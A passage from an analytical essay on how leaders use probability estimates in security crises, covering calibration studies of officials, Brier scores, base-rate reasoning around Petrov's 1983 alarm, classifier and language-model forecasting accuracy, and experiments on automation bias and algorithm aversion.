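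The experts agreed that the main harm from failure would be a higher risk of war. The ministry's director-general looked at the effect on the chance of war with Syria and said, "10 percent increase? That is a small difference." The researchers were shocked, because even a tenth of the harm of an all-out war is enormous. More than 2,300 Israeli soldiers had died in the 1973 war, so if a new war were equally deadly, a ten-point rise in its probability would mean about 230 more expected deaths.

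The minister politely called the probabilities "interesting", but he found the report unusually helpful because a few of its judgements and arguments had surprised him and made him think harder. Business executives may be similar. *Decision Making without Likelihood Judgment* (Rottenstreich and Kivetz, 2006) cites a field study by Zur Shapira in which executives imagined possible scenarios and reacted to those instead of estimating probabilities. A leader who thinks this way may learn more from the reasoning behind an estimate than from the estimate itself.

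The estimates the director-general saw were poor. Lanir and Kahneman had always thought the probabilities implausibly close to 50%. When they reread the report decades later, they found that the experts had apparently answered an easier question than the one they were asked, judging only what failed talks would cause directly. The experts said that failure would not affect the chance of a change of regime in Jordan or Saudi Arabia, but they also thought it made war more likely, and a war would surely have threatened both regimes.

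The missing effect may have been small. If failure threatened the regimes only through war, a ten-point rise in the risk of war could raise the chance of their fall by at most ten points. In any case, the director-general accepted the ten-point estimate but thought the increase did not matter. As a result, Kahneman lost much of his faith in decision analysis. However, this evidence is one official's remark, recalled by two disappointed researchers, and neither the official nor the minister was the head of government.

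### Iran in 2019: an estimate of 150 dead

On 20 June 2019, Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump approved strikes on Iranian targets that day and then called them off. He wrote on Twitter the next morning that he had asked how many people would die and that a general had answered 150. He said he had stopped the attack ten minutes before it was due because it was "not proportionate" to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

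By the president's own account, a number changed his decision. An administration official, however, told The New York Times that the figure had come from lawyers, not from a general. The lawyers had been preparing worst-case scenarios without considering whether the strike would take place by day or, as the military planned, before dawn, when fewer people might be at the sites. The official also said the estimate had reached the White House without the approval of the acting defence secretary or the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. John Bolton, then the national security adviser, also wrote in his memoir that a White House lawyer had brought Trump the figure, but Bolton had strongly favoured the strike and so had a reason to discredit the estimate.

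If the official was right, Trump treated a worst case as a forecast. Suppose, for illustration, that there was a 10% chance of 150 deaths and a 90% chance of 20. The expected toll would be 33. A president might reasonably cancel the strike in either case, but he would be weighing it against 33 expected deaths instead of 150.

Trump compared the 150 predicted deaths with the loss of an unmanned drone. The figure was not a probability, and he did not describe weighing it against the strike's chance of success. Rottenstreich and Kivetz, following the organisational theorist James March, note that people sometimes decide by asking which rule or procedure is appropriate. A rule of proportionality can make a death toll decisive even if nobody has estimated what the strike would achieve. The number may also have given Trump a reason for a decision he already preferred, since he had heard other arguments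 against a war with Iran.

### Russia in 2022: a 50% chance of nuclear use

In the autumn of 2022, as Ukrainian forces advanced, American officials feared that Russia might use a tactical nuclear weapon. Bob Woodward reports in his book *War* (2024) that their estimate of the chance rose from 5% to 10% and then to 50%. David Sanger of The New York Times reported more narrowly that the CIA had warned the likelihood might reach 50% or more if Ukrainian forces broke through the Russian lines and looked as if they might retake Crimea.

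A 50% chance of nuclear use if there is such a breakthrough is very different from a 50% chance overall. Suppose the chance of a breakthrough was one in five, and the chance of nuclear use without one was 2%. The overall probability would then be 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.02, or about 12%. Anyone who repeated "50%" without the condition would have made the danger sound about four times as great. The estimates remain secret, so the public has only journalists' accounts, which are based largely on what officials chose to tell them.

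President Biden's administration responded with warnings. Lloyd Austin, the defence secretary, called his Russian counterpart in October, and William Burns, the CIA director, met the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service in Ankara in November. The 50% estimate may have added urgency, but the intelligence behind it would have done so too, and the published accounts do not separate the two effects.

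A warning also does very little harm compared with a nuclear attack, so it would have been worth giving at 10% or even 1%. The exact probability mattered much more for choices with serious downsides, such as withholding weapons that could help Ukraine advance on Crimea. The difference between 12% and 50% could easily have changed a decision like that.

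## How accurate are the figures leaders receive?

A president who hears "50%" when the real risk is 12% may make a worse decision than one who hears no figure. Nobody can measure directly how often this happens, because crises are rare and governments keep most of the estimates secret. Researchers have instead tested officials on questions with known answers, scored hundreds of thousands of forecasts about world politics, and run trials of software.

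### A test of 1,894 officials

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports the largest test of officials. Between 2015 and 2023, Friedman surveyed 1,894 people from more than 40 countries at four military colleges in Europe and North America. About three-quarters were serving officers, and the rest were civilians from foreign ministries, intelligence agencies and similar bodies. They each read 30 to 40 statements, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, and estimated the probability that each was true. Most of the roughly 63,000 estimates concerned facts like this one, and about 2,500 were forecasts.

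Statements that the officials thought 90% likely were true only 57% of the time. When they answered 0% or 100%, they were wrong in more than a quarter of cases. All nineteen groups of officials were overconfident, and civilians did no better than officers.

Friedman compared them with two groups from outside government. The first was 775 online participants who took the same survey as a group of American officials, and the second was volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournament.

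| Stated probability | True for officials | True for online participants | True for tournament volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 55% | 55% | 75% |
| 95% | 62% | 55% | 85% |

The tournament volunteers answered different questions and could revise their forecasts, so the last column is only a rough comparison. The online participants are a better match, and they were about as overconfident as the officials. The officials had apparently not learned how much they didn't know from their careers in national security, which is understandable because their employers had rarely checked the accuracy of their judgments. In every group, participants told Friedman that they had not received this kind of feedback before.

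Officials also tended to overestimate the chance that statements in the survey were true. For 280 questions, Friedman gave some participants one version and others its opposite. He might ask half of them how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS, and the other half how likely it was that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The average probabilities for the two versions should have added up to 100%, but they added up to 110%.

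This bias could change the prime minister's decision about the hostage rescue. Suppose staff estimate a 70% chance of success, but would have estimated a 40% chance of failure if asked for that instead. The second estimate implies a 60% chance of success. Her threshold is 67%, so she would approve the rescue on the first estimate but not on the second. She could guard against this by asking half the staff for the chance of success and the other half for the chance of failure.

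### The Brier score

Earlier sections scored estimates by their squared error. The average of those squared errors is the Brier score, and lower is better. Suppose events of a certain kind happen 70% of the time. An analyst who always gives them a 90% chance is off by 0.1 when the event happens and by 0.9 when it doesn't, so the average score is:

0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.007 + 0.243 = 0.25

An analyst who always says 70% scores better:

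0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21

Someone who knows nothing and always says 50% scores 0.25, whatever happens. The overconfident analyst does no better, despite correctly judging that the event is more likely than not.

More generally, if the true frequency is *p* and the analyst says *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The first term reflects how unpredictable the event is, and only better information can reduce it. The second is the penalty for poor calibration. Because the error is squared, missing by 20 points adds four times as much to the score as missing by 10.

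The officials' average score was 0.280, where lower is better. About two-thirds of them scored worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. They had useful knowledge, since the statements they rated as more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit. Being less certain about every answer would have improved the scores of 96% of them.

Some of this overconfidence was easy to correct. Friedman chose 689 officials at random to read a note before the survey, which took an average of two minutes to read. It explained that earlier participants had been overconfident and that almost all of them would have scored better with less certainty. These officials averaged 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the 643 who did not read it (lower is better). That closed about two-fifths of the gap between officials who had not read the note and someone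 who always says 50%, who would score 0.25. Nearly all the gain came from caution rather than better knowledge of which statements were true. Each official took only one survey, so the effect may not have lasted.

### Quick answers and considered estimates

Survey answers given in seconds may be a poor guide to the accuracy of estimates that analysts have spent weeks preparing. Friedman describes three studies of real intelligence judgements, and their results conflict. David Mandel and Alan Barnes found that 1,514 Canadian forecasts were underconfident, so the analysts could safely have been more definite. Nicholas Miller found that 199 American judgements about the spread of nuclear weapons were overconfident at first but improved over time. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner found that 99 other American forecasts were overconfident on some subjects and underconfident on others.

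The Canadian analysts may have done better because their organisation checked their work, which may even have made them too cautious. A prime minister would therefore be wrong to cut such analysts' 80% estimates to 55% because of the survey. She has more reason to discount figures that advisers produce on the spot, as Obama's did when Leon Panetta asked each of them in turn. A crisis leaves less time for considered estimates, and Friedman notes that even senior officials with more time often rely on intuition.

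Officials in the later surveys who answered in words were also clearly overconfident, although the 2017 experiments had found more overconfidence in percentages than in words. Statements these officials called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time.

### What rounding costs

If people are this overconfident, the difference between 65% and 70% might be meaningless. Critics of precise estimates have argued that vaguer categories could even improve accuracy by moderating extreme answers. Friedman and colleagues tested this with 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 questions in Tetlock's tournament, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a given date.

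The researchers rounded each forecast to the middle of a band and measured how much this raised the Brier score, where a higher score means less accuracy. They did this with seven bands for the official American probability terms, three for low, moderate and high confidence, and two for phrases such as "we judge", which indicate only that something is more likely than not. The table gives the median increase across questions.

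| Forecasters | Seven official terms | Three bands | Two bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.6% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| Trained teams | 0.9% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
| Superforecasters | 1.7% | 54.7% | 141.7% |
| All forecasters | 0.9% | 7.3% | 22.1% |

Superforecasters, the top 2% of performers in each year, lost the most from rounding because their forecasts had contained the most information. The percentage increases in their error scores also look large because those scores started so low that even a small increase was proportionally large.

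Using the official seven-term scale reduced accuracy by less than 1% for most forecasters, so the test supports seven categories almost as well as it supports percentages. It provides strong evidence against vaguer language, including the levels of "confidence" that American agencies used in 2017 to describe Russia's aims in the US election. Words probably reduce accuracy more than the table suggests, because the calculation assumes that readers take each term to mean the middle of its band, and many do not.

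Rounding can also cause a large loss in one decision even when the average loss is small. With seven equal bands, it turns an estimate of 70% into 64%, which is enough to call off the hostage rescue.

Among people with similar overall accuracy, those with more education or skill with numbers were no better at using fine distinctions in probability. People who had an hour's training, worked in teams or answered more questions could use more categories. The finding about the number of questions is less certain, because a small benefit is easier to detect in a larger set of forecasts.

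The tournament questions had clear answers and usually closed within months, and the forecasters could update their estimates. The tournaments therefore didn't test how accurate analysts are when they must give a figure quickly in a crisis, with much of the information missing. But the results are evidence against the claim that world politics is too complex for estimates more precise than "likely" and "unlikely".

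### Why most alarms can be false

Like the Patriot battery in the earlier example, a warning system can be accurate and still raise many false alarms. Suppose one catches 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1% of the occasions when there is no attack. If an attack is under way on one occasion in 1,000, then 100,000 occasions would look like this:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
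| Attack | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| No attack | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,098 | 98,902 | 100,000 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms are genuine, or about 9%.

The alarm is still useful because it raises the probability of an attack from 0.1% to 9%. A 9% chance of a flood would be enough for the mayor who should evacuate a town if the chance exceeds 5%, but a 9% chance of an attack would be far too low to justify launching nuclear missiles.

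A second system can help a great deal if its errors are independent of the first one's. If it is equally accurate and also sounds an alarm, the probability of an attack rises from 9% to about 91%. If it stays silent, the probability falls back to about 0.1%. But two systems that depend on the same satellite may fail together, so a second alarm may add very little evidence of an attack.

### Stanislav Petrov's decision

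On 26 September 1983, computers at a Soviet early-warning centre indicated that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false and did not report an attack to his superiors. Some people now credit him with saving the world (Keating, 2026, *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*).

Petrov said in later interviews that he had expected a real attack to involve hundreds of missiles, not five. Ground radar had not confirmed the launches, and he did not fully trust the satellite system, which was new. It had apparently registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile engine flames.

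He had little time. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a review of American intelligence from the period by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, estimates that launch-detection satellites gave Moscow about 30 minutes' warning of missiles fired from the United States. The satellites had begun to cover all the American missile fields only that year. Soviet leaders would probably have had no more than ten minutes to decide how to respond.

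The base-rate calculation shows why Petrov's doubts were reasonable and why another officer might have disagreed. Two officers could have seen the same alarm from the invented system above, trusted the equipment equally, and still reached different conclusions. An officer who thought the chance of an attack that night was one in 1,000 should have put the chance that the alarm was genuine at 9%, while one who thought an attack had a one in ten chance should have put that figure at 92%.

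The small number of missiles was also evidence of a false alarm. If half of all false alarms showed only a few missiles, but only one real attack in 100 started that way, the more worried officer's estimate would fall from 92% to about 18%, and the calmer officer's from 9% to about 0.2%. The ground radar's failure to detect any missiles would have lowered both estimates again, but only slightly at first, because radar detects a missile later than a satellite does.

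Petrov did not do these calculations, and he later put the odds at about even. If he believed that at the time, probability alone does not explain his choice. He also had to consider that a false report might start a nuclear war. His reasoning could have been wrong, since an enemy who wanted to kill the Soviet leadership before it could respond might have begun with only a few missiles.

### The KGB's computer model

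Many Soviet leaders would have been closer to the worried officer, and a KGB computer model may have been one reason. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board describes a KGB program called VRYAN, an acronym for "surprise nuclear missile attack". KGB analysts assumed that the United States might attack without warning if it became decisively stronger, so they built the model to measure how far the Soviet Union was falling behind. The KGB began using it in 1979.

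The model combined 40,000 weighted items of military, political and economic data, and about 200 employees kept it up to date. It set American power at 100. The KGB considered the Soviet Union safe at 60 and preferred 70. By 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to 45. Below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security.

The score depended on the KGB's judgments about what to count and how much weight to give each item, although it looked like a measurement. The weights reportedly reflected the factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War, which may have had little to do with whether Ronald Reagan would order a nuclear attack. Small errors could also have mattered. If analysts had overstated American power by one-eighth, a true score of 45 would have appeared as 40.

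The score was also not a probability, so nobody could have checked its calibration. A fall from 60 to 45 showed that the Soviet Union had become relatively weaker by the model's measure, but not how much more likely an attack had become, or whether relative weakness made one likely at all. The people who built the model had supplied its central assumption about American intentions.

The Politburo, the Soviet leadership's main decision-making body, received reports from the model about once a month. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board suspected that the reports carried weight because almost all the top leaders had trained as engineers, but it conceded that it was unclear how much the model influenced them. It found no sign that the military had tied its plans to the score. The CIA's *A Cold War Conundrum* supports the narrower point that KGB foreign intelligence officers used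 a computer program when they assessed the world situation in early 1981.

American analysts made a comparable mistake without a computer. In two 1984 estimates, they wrote that they believed "strongly" that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board concluded that the evidence had never justified such certainty, although the Board had information that the analysts had lacked. According to a CIA paper, reports of the Soviet alert came mainly from British intelligence and were "fragmentary, incomplete, and ambiguous". With evidence this weak, the analysts should have expressed low confidence instead of telling the president that the Soviet fear was not real.

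### Confidence scores in unfamiliar situations

A classifier's confidence score can be well calibrated in testing and badly wrong in a new place, partly because the base rate can change. Suppose a program marks possible missile launchers in satellite images, and half of the objects it marked in testing were launchers. Among objects with a score of 80%, four out of five were launchers. The military then uses the program in a region where only one marked object in 20 is a launcher. If the program scores objects the same way as before, an object with a score of 80% now has only about a 17% chance of being a launcher.

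A score of 80% in an evenly balanced test means that the image is four times as likely to show a launcher as something else. In the new region, the odds of a launcher start at 1 to 19. Multiplying them by four gives odds of 4 to 19, which is a probability of 4/23, or about 17%. Engineers can easily make this correction if they know the new base rate, but in the first days of a war they may have to guess it.

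Classifiers can also give high scores to types of object they have never processed. Many divide 100% among the categories their developers gave them, so a high score means that a category fits better than the others, even if none fits well. If the categories are "launcher", "lorry" and "bus", a new type of farm machine may get a high score for "launcher" because it shares a few features with one, such as a long tube on a wheeled base.

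Developers can add a check for unusual images or a "none of these" category, but they must still choose examples of the unusual from what they have already seen. An enemy will look for whatever they left out. War on the Rocks warns that an adversary could feed a system decoy formations and false signals without tampering with its software. A convincing decoy should get a high score because it resembles the real thing.

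The best remedy is to check scores against confirmed cases from the new situation. This may work several weeks into a campaign, once patrols have inspected enough objects. It helps little on the first night, when a leader most needs to know whether about 80% of the objects scored at 80% are identified correctly.

### Language models as forecasters

Language models draw on far more material than a classifier, so they can at least attempt almost any question. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested several models on 300 yes-or-no questions from Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. The answers all became known after the models' training data ended. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.227.

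This score is only slightly better than the 0.25 that comes from always saying 50%. If 40% of the events on such a list happened, someone who knew only that and said 40% every time would score 0.24. The researchers compare the model with human superforecasters, who typically score 0.15 to 0.20, and conclude that language models are weaker at judging their own uncertainty than at forecasting. But the human scores come from earlier research on similar questions, so they do not show how superforecasters would have scored on these 300. Newer models may do better.

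*LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) reported a more favourable result for football forecasts. It averaged the probabilities that seven model versions gave for a home win, a draw and an away win a day before each match. These averages broadly matched how often each outcome occurred, with no consistent bias. Averaging may have helped, because one model's overconfidence in the home side can offset another's in the visitors, but an officer who asks only one model does not get this benefit.

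Each model also rated its overall confidence in its forecast. The model's favoured result occurred in 49.8% of the least confident group of forecasts and 73.1% of the most confident group. The ratings helped to identify the better forecasts, but they were not probabilities of being right. A commander could use similar ratings to decide which forecasts to check first, but not to decide whether a mission's chance of success is above 67%.

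Models also have advantages in football that they lack in a crisis, because teams play every week under the same rules and there are records of many thousands of matches. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) tested models in conditions closer to those a leader faces, using questions about a conflict that was still unfolding. The models scored 0.72 on average, with individual scores between 0.63 and 0.75. The researchers took this to mean that the models' probabilities broadly fitted the course of events.

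This evidence is encouraging but limited. The questions all concerned one conflict, so a model that guessed the conflict's general direction could have got many of them right. The researchers allowed at least a week for each event to happen and acknowledge that a different deadline could have changed some of the answers. They also think part of the gap between models came from how the models phrased their responses. An average score also does not measure whether events given a 70% chance happened 70% of the time.

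The Kalshi researchers warn that the wording of a question could also affect a model's calibration. A sensible precaution would be for the officer to ask separately for the chances of success and failure. If the answers don't add up to 100%, as with 70% and 45%, at least one of them is wrong.

### The US Air Force's 97%

A figure can depend heavily on the test that produced it, as a 2025 Air Force trial in Las Vegas shows. Software plans were rated 97% viable and human plans 48%, but the 97% was the best tool's result, not the average. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that seven teams took part, six from industry and one from the Air Force.

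Choosing the best of several results tends to exaggerate how good the winner is. Suppose six equally good tools each produced 30 plans, and every plan had an 85% chance of being viable. The highest score would average about 93% by luck alone. Neither Henley's account nor the Breaking Defense report *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) gives the number of plans behind the 97%, so a reader cannot tell how much luck contributed.

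The human participants would probably have scored higher in their normal work. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, told Breaking Defense that organisers deliberately took them outside their usual training and put them under pressure. Most knew air operations but also had to plan for land, sea, space and cyberspace. They had one hour and about 20 pages of unfamiliar documents, and many forgot or misremembered what they had read.

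The software received the same documents, but the best tool's vendor had cleaned them up first. The result still has some value, because staff in a real crisis also face unfamiliar problems and forget things under stress, and a tool that stores every missile's range would help them. But there may be no time to prepare the data in a crisis, and some of it will be missing or false.

The software did less well in an earlier trial in the same series. It produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while people took 16 minutes to produce three, but its plans "weren't necessarily completely viable", according to Major General Robert Claude. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), which quotes him, reports that the errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. The Department of War described the software's accuracy in that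 trial as "on par with human performance", and said that in one case a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

The later trial was not a strong test of whether developers had solved the weather problem. Henley reports that the simulation did not fully include weather, so staff added effects such as airfield closures by hand. Ohlund said his team saw no invented information in the software's output, but that none of the tools was ready for operational use. Producing possible plans was only one of 13 steps towards an order a unit could carry out.

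A workable attack plan may still fail when the defenders fight back. If workable plans succeed 60% of the time, a plan with a 97% chance of being workable has about a 58% chance of success.

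## Do people under pressure over-trust or reject a system's advice?

After a real accident, it can be hard to tell whether officers relied on a machine too much or too little, as the dispute over the Vincennes shows. Experiments avoid this problem because the researchers decide when the machine is right and can count how often people follow it. But the results conflict. Some participants abandoned correct answers because a machine disagreed with them, while others trusted the machine less than a human colleague or seem to have ignored it.

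Early evidence of over-trust comes from flight simulators. In a small 1992 NASA study, an automatic checklist advised crews to shut down one engine because of fire damage, although the ordinary instruments showed that the other engine was in worse condition. Three-quarters of the crews with the automatic checklist followed its advice, despite having the contrary evidence in front of them. Linda Skitka later cited the study in her research on automation bias.

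### Knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran a much larger test with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used an aircraft's features to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's. They first did five untimed practice rounds and learned after each one whether they had been right. In the ten test rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to decide, and some of the aircraft's features were partly or completely hidden.

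In most test rounds, participants gave an answer, received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right. They also varied how they described the adviser, saying either that it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or that its testing and training were still under way.

People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% for people with somewhat more background and 16% for those with the most. "Background" here combines factual knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. Horowitz and Kahn compare the pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. On this view, complete beginners distrust AI, people with a little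 knowledge trust it too readily, and experts know when to check it.

The evidence about experts is limited. On a scale from 0 to 1, three-quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31 for AI background, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly. The rate of changed answers is also not an error rate, because it counts people who corrected an error after good advice as well as people who gave up a right answer after bad advice.

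The study offers better evidence that knowledge of AI helps people tell good advice from bad. Among participants who had done poorly in practice, about half of the changes that those with little AI background made after AI advice were improvements, compared with nearly 70% for those with the most.

Many participants also had good reason to listen to advice. They averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in the practice rounds, barely better than guessing. Those who got every practice round wrong later changed their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with perfect scores. It is sensible for people who are bad at a task to rely more on an adviser if the adviser is good. In this experiment, though, the advice was right only about half the time, regardless of how well tested the adviser was said to be. Some of what looks like automation bias may therefore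 be reasonable trust in a misleading description.

### Military training

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets changed their answers in 6.5% of rounds, and the comparison group in 11.6%. The paper's summary tables give higher rates, 14% and 23%, but the ratio is similar.

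The cadets changed their answers more often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5% of rounds) than when its testing was described as unfinished (4.6%). Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made almost no difference to them. The young members of the public hardly reacted to either distinction.

To measure automation bias directly, the researchers looked at the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the right answer. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice in 3.9% of these rounds, compared with 9.0% for the public. These are percentages of all the easier rounds, including those in which the AI was right. Using a statistical model that allowed for other differences between the groups, the researchers estimated that cadets had about an 8% chance of following the AI when it was wrong, compared with about 18% for the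 public.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of the easier rounds, and conclude that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias. This figure is doubtful because the paper describes these as rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the analysis includes 516 of them, which seems too many. Each of the 236 cadets had five easier rounds, and the advice came from an AI in about 44% of rounds, so there were only about 520 easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI agreed with the cadet.

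If the analysis included rounds in which the cadet and the AI already agreed on the right answer, it counted keeping that answer as rejecting advice, and the true rate of aversion could be much lower. The finding about wrong advice is more reliable. Cadets had been right in 77% of practice rounds and the public in 52%, so the cadets probably started with more right answers, yet they gave up fewer after wrong advice.

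The researchers think training explains the difference but say they cannot prove it. West Point teaches all its cadets about military technology and AI, and in the survey the cadets were more cautious about AI than the public. On balance, they disagreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the public agreed. But in this smaller sample, AI background did not predict who would follow wrong advice, so the cadets' advantage may have come from something else. All the cadets were at an American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries and had taken the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

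### Strikes that could kill civilians

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, used a more realistic setting than identifying aircraft on a screen, where mistakes have no consequences for the participant. According to the abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, the researchers built a detailed replica of a real AI targeting system and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They found "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike was likely to cause a high level of harm to civilians and civilian property. The aversion weakened when the system explained its recommendations.

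Shereshevsky describes what appears to be the same study in more detail. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system. This difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information, and the researchers found no automation bias.

People who prefer human intelligence may still not examine a machine's recommendations carefully. If officers approve 90% of targets proposed by colleagues and 80% of those proposed by software, they trust the software less but could still be approving most of its mistakes. A preference for human intelligence counts as algorithm aversion only if the system is more accurate than the intelligence officers.

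Greater caution about software when civilians are at risk can also be reasonable. Suppose an officer thinks a human source is right 90% of the time and the system 85%. If a mistake would harm few people, the officer might approve any strike with at least a 70% chance of hitting the right target, and would act on either source. If a mistake would kill a family, the officer might require 88%, and would then act only on the human source, even though their opinion of the software has not changed.

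The effect of explanations is also encouraging, because an officer who sees why the system chose a target can check the reasoning. The abstract reports that explanations led to "more thoughtful evaluations". But an explanation that raises trust in every recommendation, right or wrong, would do harm as well as good. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which explanations that were too simple or too demanding made misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who knew little about AI.

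People sometimes defer to a machine even when the stakes are high. In two other experiments, participants had to identify threats and decide whether to kill, with a robot advising them. When the robot disagreed with them at random, they reversed their decisions in most cases and became much less accurate. Those who thought the robot was intelligent were more likely to defer to it. It made no difference whether the robot was physically present or on a screen, but people trusted the most humanlike version slightly more than the least humanlike one. The stakes were similar to those of the Israeli decisions, but these participants were unsure of what they had seen, and the robot directly challenged their first judgement.

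### When people can see for themselves

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* (Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues) found neither over-trust nor aversion among 81 trainee officers tested at the Australian Defence Force Academy in 2024. Each trainee played a gunner using a remote-controlled weapon to protect soldiers on a reconnaissance mission, and watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds. In each clip a stranger appeared, sometimes armed and sometimes carrying only a phone or a camera. The trainees could shoot by clicking the mouse, but their orders allowed this only if they had positively identified hostile intent.

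Some clips had on-screen labels naming the objects in view, like those that image-recognition software produces. The labels were correct in some clips and wrong in others, but neither kind made a statistically significant difference to whether the trainees chose correctly.

The labels could have been useful, because the trainees made many mistakes. In the sharper version of the footage, the published estimates imply that trainees chose correctly about 93% of the time when the stranger had a rifle, but only about 29% of the time when he had a camera. These percentages assume the usual formula for such models and average values for the clip's other features. If they are roughly right, the trainees shot most of the people holding cameras, and correct labels did not noticeably help.

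The researchers had warned the trainees that labels could be wrong, which may have led some to disregard them all. The researchers also suggest that people trust what they see for themselves more than information from an unfamiliar tool. A sample of 81 is too small to rule out a modest effect of the labels. Still, the study casts doubt on an assumption that writers on both sides of the debate tend to make, that soldiers will at least pay attention to the software's output.

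### Time limits

Time pressure is central to the fear that leaders will defer to machines. Citing earlier research, Horowitz and Kahn treat it as settled that tight time limits make automation bias more likely. In their own harder rounds, participants were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answers after AI advice. But these rounds could also hide a feature of the aircraft completely, so the increase may reflect poor visibility as much as time pressure. It is reasonable for people who cannot see the tail to give more weight to advice that might be more accurate than their own judgment.

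Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested time pressure separately. In three preregistered experiments at the Wharton School, 1,372 participants could use an AI assistant while solving puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that first comes to mind is usually wrong. In the test's best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs five.

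Shaw and Nave controlled whether an AI assistant answered correctly. People did much better when it did. On one standard measure the gap was 0.81, about the difference between 70% and 30% correct. According to The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'*, participants accepted the assistant's wrong answers 80% of the time. Shaw and Nave use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Using the assistant also made participants more confident, even after it had misled them.

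In the second experiment, participants worked under time pressure. A correct assistant made up for some of the accuracy they lost by hurrying, but a faulty one still reduced their accuracy. In the third experiment, participants were paid for each correct answer and given feedback, but the faulty assistant still made them less accurate. People had also followed the faulty assistant when they had no time limit, so giving a decision maker more time may not be enough to prevent over-trust. But someone with very little time may do better with a reliable system than alone.

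Participants were more likely to follow the faulty assistant if they trusted AI more, disliked effortful thinking, or scored lower on a measure of reasoning ability. A senior official may well differ from the average participant in all three respects, but seniority does not guarantee scepticism about AI.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that advice can also make people less willing to admit they have no answer, even when the advice is wrong and they have a financial reason to be accurate. In a crisis, admitting ignorance is often the first step towards waiting for better information. A prime minister who doesn't know where the hostages are might order another night of surveillance, but she might be less inclined to do so once software has flagged a building.

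### Workload and systems that are almost always right

In a 2016 review, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera reported more automation bias with consistently accurate systems. The target-identification experiments probably underestimate this extra bias, because Horowitz and Kahn's participants could not have lost the habit of checking in ten rounds with an adviser that was wrong about half the time.

A short test is also a poor way to study rare errors. If a system is wrong once in 50 cases, only about 18% of people would see an error in ten cases. The others could follow the system every time without making a mistake, so the test would not show how they respond to bad advice. A realistic test would have to run for hundreds of cases, with errors appearing only after users had come to expect none.

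Workload also matters, because an officer with several jobs has less attention left for checking the system's advice. The Wharton puzzles and the aircraft test gave people one problem at a time, whereas an officer in a headquarters might be following three screens and a radio while a colleague asks for an answer. People changed their answers more often in the harder aircraft rounds, which were meant to increase mental load, but that result does not show how people would respond after six hours on shift.

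Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the aircraft test also could not detect errors of omission, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice. A busy officer may be especially prone to these errors.

### Expertise in the task

Expertise in the task seems to make people less willing to take advice. Participants who did well in the aircraft practice rounds changed their answers less often, except when the adviser was a well-tested human analyst. Hood (2023), in a monograph for the US National Intelligence University, found a similar pattern in a controlled study where an AI program recommended settings for a computer display. People who rated themselves as non-experts were more likely to accept the recommendations when these appeared in a different form each time. A follow-up survey suggested that they did so deliberately.

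Experienced professionals in Hood's study became more accurate when the program's recommendations were easier to explain, but they engaged only reluctantly with the more sophisticated algorithms. Experts may therefore resist a tool that would help them. This could be harmful in a crisis, when the most experienced people often have the most influence.

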